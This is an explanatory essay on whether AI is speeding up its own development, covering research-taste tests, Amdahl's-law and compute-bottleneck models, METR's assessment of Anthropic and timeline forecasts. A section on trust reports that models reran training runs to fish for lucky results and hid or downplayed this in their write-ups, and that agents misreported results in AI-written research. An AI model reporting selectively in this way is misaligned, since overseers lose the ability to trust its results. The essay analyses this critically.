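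| Best result | 2.3x the experts' efficiency | 15% of the method's gain | A score of 2 out of 6 |

When an AI gets a score after every attempt, it can make up for mediocre ideas by trying many of them and keeping what works. Without a score, it has to judge its own progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.06x. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the hidden-score version, so their efficiency might have fallen just as much.

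Epoch AI's test also uses a comparison that is much harder to match, because SDPO worked well enough to be published and for Epoch AI to choose it, whereas most research ideas fail. A typical expert given a few days to invent a new training method would probably not match it either. The test shows that AI couldn't reliably produce a successful innovation on demand, which hardly any human researcher can do.

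A company couldn't replace its researchers with an AI that is superb at improving a score but still gives up on an open question after five hours. A simple extrapolation that ignores these differences would have a model match the best researcher within three months at the measured pace. It assumes that P-Zero's best experts are about as good as the median researcher at a leading company, which would put Opus 5.5, at 2.3x, less than one doubling below the best researcher's 4x.

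On the other hand, much AI research consists of improving a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If people only have to choose the problems and define the scores, a few of them might be able to direct a very large number of agents.

### Trust may be a bigger obstacle than taste

Most forecasts assume that AI will automate coding before research taste. The *TasteVal* results suggest that some kinds of taste may come first. Halstead concluded in August 2026 that the results are also a reason to expect AC sooner, because if human-level taste is closer than the forecasters thought, human-level coding probably is too.

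Producing work that a company can trust without checking may then be automated last, after both coding and taste. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes it much less useful.

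Suppose one idea in ten works, and a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good in a single run. Out of 100 ideas, ten work and four or five look good by luck, so about two-thirds of the apparent successes are real. If an agent instead runs each useless idea ten times and reports only the best run, about 36 of them look good. Only about a fifth of the apparent successes are real in that case, so the company will waste most of its follow-up experiments.

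These models noticed that a result might be luck and reported the result anyway, whereas a researcher with poor taste wouldn't have noticed. A company can partly compensate for mediocre taste by running more experiments, but misleading reports are much harder to compensate for, because more experiments produce more reports to check.

The problem also appears in other AI-written research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. No paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, and only three of the nine agents produced even one paper that passed the integrity review.

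But AI doesn't always mislead. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Agents helping with parts of the work misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. In the *TasteVal* test, an AI auditor found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn think this is partly because they designed the instructions and tasks to discourage cheating.

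These results suggest that companies can reduce the problem with clear rules and a second AI that checks the work. That may not be enough for full automation, because a company that relies only on AI researchers must also trust the AI checker. A SAR must meet this standard by definition, but the linear extrapolation of taste doesn't include it. Halstead's concern that poor judgment and untrustworthiness could hold back AC suggests that they might also delay coding automation.

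According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November report on Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This is evidence that no obstacle is already holding AI back. But people at Anthropic were still supervising the work, and by the company's own measure none of it was fully autonomous in August. If the main obstacle is that nobody can rely on unchecked results, it will slow research most when a company tries to remove the people who check them.

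Deciding what to scale combines both problems. Someone has to judge whether a small experiment's result will hold in a training run that costs far more, and whether the report of that result is accurate. None of the three experiments tested this kind of judgment. It will be hard to test, because even the richest company can't afford to repeat its largest training runs just to compare an AI's choices with a person's.

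## How a few unautomated tasks limit the speed of research

The people who choose a company's experiments and check the results can limit the speed of its research, however fast AI does the rest of the work. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instant, the other half takes as long as before, so the team works at most twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel.

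Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. That share now takes 100*p*/*s* hours, while the rest still takes 100(1 − *p*). Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90% of the work 30 times as fast, that part takes three hours and the rest still takes ten. The project then takes 13 hours, a speedup of 7.7x. If AI does 99% of the work at the same speed, the project takes 4.3 hours, a speedup of 23x. Automating the next 9% therefore adds more to the speedup than automating the first 90%.

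### When more code can make up for less judgment

Amdahl's law gives the right speedup only if people can move to whatever work remains. If half of a company's staff can only write code, they can't help choose experiments once coding is automated, so the gain may be much smaller than 2x.

The law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose a researcher spends five days thinking about each idea and five days coding it, and one idea in five works. Each success takes 50 days. With only one day of thought per idea, one in ten would work, and each success would take 60 days. Careful thought is worth the time as long as coding is slow. If coding becomes instant, the careful method takes 25 days per success, but the quick one takes only ten. The researcher switches and becomes five times as productive, although the law allowed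 only 2x. (The quick method also needs twice as many experiments per success, so it works only if the company has the chips.)

Economists describe how well one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, research output *Y* depends on the amount of code, *n*, and the amount of other work, *o*, both measured relative to their level before AI:

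*Y* = (β*n*^ρ + (1 − β)*o*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

β is the share of time that people spent coding before AI. As σ falls to zero, the two kinds of work become perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and output equals the smaller of *n* and *o*. Economists call this limiting case a Leontief function. At σ = 1 the function becomes *n*^β × *o*^(1 − β), known as Cobb-Douglas, in which each doubling of code multiplies output by the same factor. Above 1, code can replace other work fairly easily.

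If people divide their time as productively as possible, making coding *g* times as fast speeds up the whole job by:

total speedup = (β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (σ − 1))

Setting σ to zero turns this formula into Amdahl's law, which Kwa used in the February 2026 model for METR. Kwa gave the AI Futures Model's typical setting as ρ = −2, which means σ = 1/3. The table applies the formula to different shares of the work, each sped up 30 times.

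| Share of work sped up 30x | Perfect complements (σ = 0) | Weak substitution (σ = 1/3) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 2.4x | 5.5x |
| 90% | 7.7x | 12x | 21x |
| 95% | 12x | 17x | 25x |
| 99% | 23x | 26x | 29x |

Automating 99% of research tasks instead of 90% triples the speed of research if the tasks are perfect complements, but adds only about a third under Cobb-Douglas, where doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. The last few percent of tasks therefore matter most when other tasks can't substitute for them.

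### What eight times as much code implies

σ is hard to measure directly, but the amount of code people write gives some evidence. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become overall.

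Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. If research required code and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding would at most double the amount of code. Researchers would spend all their time on the other work, get twice as much of it done, and need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that extra code is useful even without a matching increase in other work.

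Under Cobb-Douglas, the researchers' speedup is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Other values of σ give similar answers:

| σ | Speedup of coding needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If σ is low, researchers shift much of their time from coding to other work, so AI must make coding extremely fast to produce so much code in the little time left for it. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough. Kwa thought coding was unlikely to be more than 23 times as fast or to take less than 17% of researchers' time. If that is right, σ is at least 0.5.

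The answers are so close partly by coincidence, because σ has the least effect when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. With 20-fold growth, the same calculation would give 3.4x for σ = 0.5 and 4.5x for σ = 1.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Any help from AI with other tasks would raise the estimate. Kwa settled on about 2.5x.

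Others at METR disagreed, arguing that AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa replied that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so extra lines can't explain much of the later rise to 8x.

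The extra code may also be worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. One colleague suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and, by the square-root formula, a speedup of 1.6x. Readers of the post added that much of Anthropic's new code is for products, which bring in customers without speeding up research, and that people may write more code because managers can easily count it.

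Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well and concludes that the extra code must be valuable. Another reader argued that someone confident that code can't replace judgment could instead conclude that the researchers are spending their time badly. The code count alone doesn't show which conclusion is right. It makes strict complementarity less likely, but it doesn't establish a speedup above 2x.

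### From faster coding to faster progress

An engineer can save a lot of time on individual tasks while the company's research speeds up only slightly. METR (2026) had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken by hand. For the seven METR staff who produced the transcripts, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures overstate how much more useful work people did, because they include tasks nobody would have bothered with before AI.

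Labor uplift is a better measure of AI's value to a company. In one version, which Ryan Greenblatt defines in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a labor uplift of 4x means that AI is as valuable as having employees who work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less. In April 2026 Greenblatt put Anthropic's labor uplift at roughly 1.55x, far below the 4x that its staff had reported in a survey.

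Even labor uplift differs from the pace of progress, because research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose AI helps a team prepare 300 experiments a week instead of 100, but the company's chips can run only 100. The team can choose the best 100, but it can't triple the amount it learns. A simple formula for this is:

speed of research = (labor uplift)^*a* × (growth in experiment compute)^(1 − *a*)

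With an illustrative exponent of 0.4 and a fixed supply of chips, the 7.7x speedup from the first example makes research only 2.3 times as fast. The company would need a labor uplift of 3.8x to make research 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess for the exponent is 0.55, and he found anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labor | Speed of research with 7.7x labor | Labor uplift needed for 1.7x research |
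|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8x | 5.9x |
| 0.4 | 2.3x | 3.8x |
| 0.55 | 3.1x | 2.6x |
| 0.7 | 4.2x | 2.1x |

These figures cover research into better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't speed up. So for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, research would have to run 2.05 times as fast. That takes a labor uplift of 3.7x with Greenblatt's exponent, or 6x with an exponent of 0.4. This is why Lifland and colleagues considered a 1.7x pace of progress a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive.

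It also means that, if Amdahl's law holds strictly, faster coding alone probably can't produce such a pace. If coding was half the work, instant coding at most doubles effective labor, and even an exponent of 0.7 then makes research only 1.6 times as fast. Either AI also helps with other work, extra code replaces some of that work, or something other than AI adds to the pace.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much labor uplift is needed to double overall progress. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, and Greenblatt thought the AI Futures Model would require about 8x. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x if it was referring to the 4x from its survey. Greenblatt was very skeptical of that figure. But Anthropic may have meant only that the survey answers would have to reach 40x, and people's answers don't necessarily match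 any exact definition of uplift.

### How much chips limit research

In the strongest version of the compute limit, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled it this way in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would make progress no faster than it does today.

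Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the more easily a company can replace one with the other, the more its compute per employee should have risen. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

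But experiments have also grown, because some ideas need testing at close to the size of the latest models. Although each calculation had become cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could run, instead of its total computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

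Neither estimate deserves much weight. The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

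*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, called these results inconclusive. It suggests an easy way to get better evidence, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Company spending is another clue to the exponent on labor. If a company spends efficiently, labor's share of its research budget should equal that exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of about 0.33. However, this measures the value of hiring more people, and making the same people faster is worth more. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so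 OpenAI evidently thought many more experiments were worth paying for.

Small experiments can't always replace large ones. By another estimate in the paper, better pretraining algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company that tests ideas only on small models could therefore miss some of the most valuable ones.

A version of Amdahl's law also applies to the algorithms themselves. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, perhaps because its results are easy to check. Cutting that process's cost by 90% cuts the total by only 45%, and further improvements can never cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, which end unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

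Some evidence also counts against a strict compute limit, the view that extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace, which METR attributes mostly to AI, while its training compute grew no faster than before. This doesn't test a more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. The argument also depends on how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from extra experiment compute.

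*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company that uses as many chips in total as today's leaders but has far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of very fast AI researchers to make much more. It is convincing that the slow company would make much less progress, but the conclusion about the fast one doesn't necessarily follow, because a company with too few researchers may leave its chips idle, while one with plenty may already keep them busy with good experiments.

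A company with vast amounts of AI labor could also move to projects that need more thought and fewer chips, as the AI Futures Project noted in December 2025. Its model leaves this out, so it may overstate how much compute limits research. But AI labor also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

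In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their rough calculation suggests that AI's feedback on its own development isn't yet strong enough to sustain one. For that, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Even if Anthropic's survey was right, a rise from no uplift to 4x over 16 points is only 9% per point. That figure also assumes that research speeds up as much as engineers do. With an exponent of 0.4 on labor, it falls to about 3.5%. Both percentages are averages since early 2025, and Whitfill and Cunningham think the effect of each point has been growing.

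### The time from automated coding to automated research

These limits largely determine how much an Automated Coder (AC) would shorten the wait for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated the time between such milestones by taking the time people would need without AI and dividing it by AI's speedup of research. The table shows the results for a gap that would take people three years, with an exponent of 0.4 on labor. Both numbers are illustrative.

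| What AI does once AC arrives | Labor uplift | Speed of research | Time from AC to SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coding, which was half the work, with perfect complements | 2x | 1.3x | 27 months |
| All coding, with weak substitution (σ = 1/3) | 2.8x | 1.5x | 24 months |
| 90% of all research work, 30 times as fast | 7.7x | 2.3x | 16 months |
| 99% of all research work, 30 times as fast | 23x | 3.5x | 10 months |

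If AC automates coding and nothing else, it saves only 9 to 12 months out of three years. It saves more if AI can already do much of the other work by then. The tests of research taste suggest that AI may be good at choosing experiments for a fixed goal before it can do all the coding, while people still handle open-ended questions. In that case, a company could start closer to the third row than the first. Its research would also speed up as AI took over more of the remaining work, so assuming a constant speed overstates the wait.

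Even full automation of research wouldn't necessarily make progress explosive. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* considers a case where AI does all the research, but improvements in AI speed up further research too little to keep progress accelerating. With Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall progress becomes 2.1 times as fast.

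Before SAR, people may also have to check the AI's work. If checking takes 5% of the effort that the research used to take, labor uplift can't exceed 20x under Amdahl's law, even if AI does everything else instantly. A company could check less to go faster, but false results would then waste some of the chips it needs for real progress.

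## Whether AI already speeds up its own development

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, even though shortages of chips and human judgment limit how much AI can speed up research. No other finding moved forecasts as much that year. A higher benchmark score moves the expected arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) a few months earlier, but if better AI also speeds up AI progress, every remaining step takes less time.

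The estimate surprised people who had studied the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A few METR researchers, whose combined hours equaled those of two and a half full-time employees, investigated Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the researchers use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

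Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders therefore know that METR's full case is stronger than the published one, but not by how much. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause of the acceleration.

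Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The newest internal models make a single jump less plausible, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

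Forecasters need to distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting speedup. A company that normally gains 15 points a year might gain an extra 15 from one lucky discovery. Its pace would double that year, then return to 15 points the next.

METR's other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so that part of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores misleading.

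The table shows how much it matters which figure is right. It starts from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 medians for AC, made when the group estimated current progress at 15 ECI points a year, about the old pace. It then divides the time left between November and those median dates by a constant speedup.

| Forecaster | Median in August 2026 | If progress is 1.4 times as fast | If progress is twice as fast |
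|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Late July 2027 | May 2027 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | May 2028 | December 2027 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | February 2029 | June 2028 |

The calculation is crude. The August forecasts already included some acceleration by AI, so dividing the whole wait counts part of that acceleration twice and makes the dates too early. But the dates will be too late if the pace keeps increasing.

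### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's April statement about Claude Mythos Preview, which attributed the gains it could identify to human research. So the evidence that AI is driving the acceleration covers well under a year.

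Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure follows if speedups from different causes multiply:

AI's contribution = (total speedup)^(AI's share)

If the total speedup is 2x and AI's share of it is 80%, AI contributes 2^0.8 = 1.74x and everything else contributes 1.15x. Using the measured total of 1.9x instead gives 1.67x for AI, which also rounds to 1.7x. The next table shows how AI's contribution changes with the total speedup and AI's share.

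| Total speedup | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 1.4x | 1.31x | 1.18x |
| 1.9x | 1.67x | 1.38x |
| 2x | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x | 2.41x | 1.73x |

Even if AI's share really is 80%, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2x to 2.4x, because METR considered totals from 1.3x to 3x plausible. The two inputs also don't quite match, because the 1.9x is an average for the year since October 2025 and the 80% refers to the acceleration at the end of that year.

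Cotra estimates that AI would have to provide a labor uplift of perhaps 10x to double the overall pace of progress, though substantially more or less is plausible. Greenblatt's formula gives a lower figure because it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra's estimate does. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

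### What Anthropic has told the public

Anthropic's statements changed a good deal during 2026. In April, as Kwa notes, the company wrote that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress and mainly helped with engineering, not research judgment. In July, Kwa thought AI could double the pace within the next year or so.

On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*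 (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite and put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

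If the 1.97x refers to research alone, it fits the AI Futures Project's figure well. If, as Greenblatt assumes, a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, speeding up research 1.97x makes overall progress 1.65 times as fast. But both numbers come from Anthropic's data, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock offering filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

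METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What staff surveys can show

The largest estimates of uplift come from Anthropic's employees. Their typical answer rose from 1.25x to 4x between two surveys seven months apart, and reached 12x in informal polls in October 2026. Staff answered these polls by reacting to a chat message with an emoji that stood for how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

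Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 cited a survey about how employees used the company's models. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

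The survey that gave 4x has similar problems. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt asked Anthropic for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. He also wanted the company to state its own precisely defined estimate instead of leaving readers to interpret the survey.

Controlled trials would be better, but they have become hard to run. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that METR's second trial with open-source developers lost keen AI users, and that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for that trial probably also changed who took part.

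Another option is to ask what people would give up to keep the AI. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, in which a 7x labor uplift was enough to make AI progress about 1.6 times as fast. Two weeks later, Tadepalli worked out that a 7x uplift would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier models.

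These percentages assume that speeding researchers up helps much more than adding researchers, so that making everyone 7 times as fast helps as much as having about 49 times as many researchers. They also assume Greenblatt's formula for how labor and compute combine. The table applies both assumptions to other levels of uplift.

| Labor uplift | Share of researchers the company would give up | Share of experiment compute it would give up |
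|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% |
| 2.5x | 84% | 67% |
| 4x | 94% | 82% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | 99% | 95% |

The median OpenAI researcher would give up either 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers are close to the first row. That makes them more credible, because wild guesses would probably not fit together so well.

The assumptions probably break down in the last rows, because no company could run its experiments with 1% of its researchers. Still, a company that would give up 99% of its researchers to keep its AI would be close to having a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Anthropic wasn't close in August, when, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led only 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

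A rough calculation shows that 12x fits that figure badly. If the work Claude led took people no time, and all the work still had to get done in the old proportions, they would be only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 12x, they would also have to do the remaining 74% of the work about nine times as fast as before. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the automation measure classifies who leads a task and doesn't test whether AI can outperform researchers.

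Tadepalli suggests two reasons people might report such high numbers. They may remember the tasks on which AI helped most. Tadepalli's own review of METR's report took eight hours instead of about a week, a 5x speedup, but most other work didn't speed up that much. The wording may also matter, since someone who readily answers "12x" might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

Measures of activity don't show whether AI is speeding up its own development either. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models has grown 100-fold, which shows that agents are doing far more work, but not how much that work is worth. The same is true of the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge, which rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring.

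### Could more experiments explain it?

Tadepalli's main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, research would be 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even without help from AI. That would explain almost a third of a doubling on a multiplicative scale.

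A company whose researchers become more productive also has more reason to buy chips for them. If AI triples the number of good ideas they can test, the company gains more from each additional chip. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is counted.

Greenblatt's exponents are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, so if experiment compute rises in proportion to labor uplift, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration in research and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way would attribute 44% to AI.

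This would also make Anthropic's pace much easier to explain. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, and we ignore that ideas get harder to find, doubling overall progress takes a labor uplift of 5.3x. If experiment compute rises along with uplift, 2.5x is enough, which matches Kwa's July estimate of how much coding agents had sped up Anthropic's researchers.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had that many chips. Kwa put compute growth at about threefold a year. If experiment compute was on the same trend, Anthropic would have needed about 7.5 times as many chips for experiments as a year earlier. Its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so it could perhaps have paid for them, but chips are scarce and it also needed them to serve customers. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli hasn't seen, so its 80% figure may already allow for some growth in experiment compute. Anthropic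 could settle much of this by publishing how fast its experiment compute grew.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is indirectly responsible for what those chips contributed. The cause of the speedup matters for forecasts because a company can't keep increasing its experiment compute faster and faster without eventually running out of money or chips. AI's help can keep growing without that limit, at least for a while. If Tadepalli is right, the doubled pace could still last for a year or two, but it is less likely to rise to three or four times the original pace.

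### Does the index measure the right progress?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which AI is strongest. METR also separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the unreleased models in its assessment. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

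If only the easily scored part of engineering is improving twice as fast, and the rest is improving at the old pace, the rest will determine when AC arrives. Lifland's August median of January 2030 would need little change. OpenAI's figures on tasks its researchers delegate suggest something in between, because agents' success rates on these tasks are also rising fast, but from a much lower level.

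The tests are also getting less useful. In their November update on public models, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, small differences in the remaining tasks can greatly change the estimated pace. This is another reason to take METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x as seriously as its central figure.

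Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, arguing that if AI's help with research had become decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Six months before Tadepalli's post, Google's best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. By late November, Google's newest Gemini models scored very well on benchmarks, although its own data on research automation resembled OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic.

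Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic's internal models are probably still ahead of Google's. A company can also catch up by copying methods or using more chips, even if AI is doing much of its rival's research. So DeepMind's return is good evidence against a runaway lead, but only weak evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

### From uplift to a date

The simple growth formula from the AI Futures Project shows how much the disagreement about uplift affects the date. The next table starts in early November 2026 and assumes that AC arrives when uplift reaches 20x, as Kokotajlo did in August. The two doubling times are Kokotajlo's five months and the 3.5 months that the AI Futures Project derived from Anthropic's two earlier surveys. (Taken at face value, the rise from 1.25x to 4x means that the gain doubled about every two months, but the group corrected for Claude Mythos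 Preview being above the company's long-term trend.)

| Uplift in November 2026 | Basis | AC if the gain doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | Polls of Anthropic's staff | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| 7x | Tadepalli's first explainer | July 2027 | April 2027 |
| 2.5x | Kwa's estimate from July | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.3x | OpenAI's researchers, compared with GPT-5.2 | May 2029 | August 2028 |

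The lower rows are probably too pessimistic about coding. The 20x is for coding alone, but the figures in the first column cover all of a researcher's work, which AI speeds up less. Kwa's figure was also four months old by November, and OpenAI's leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The first row is implausibly early because 12x is itself implausible.

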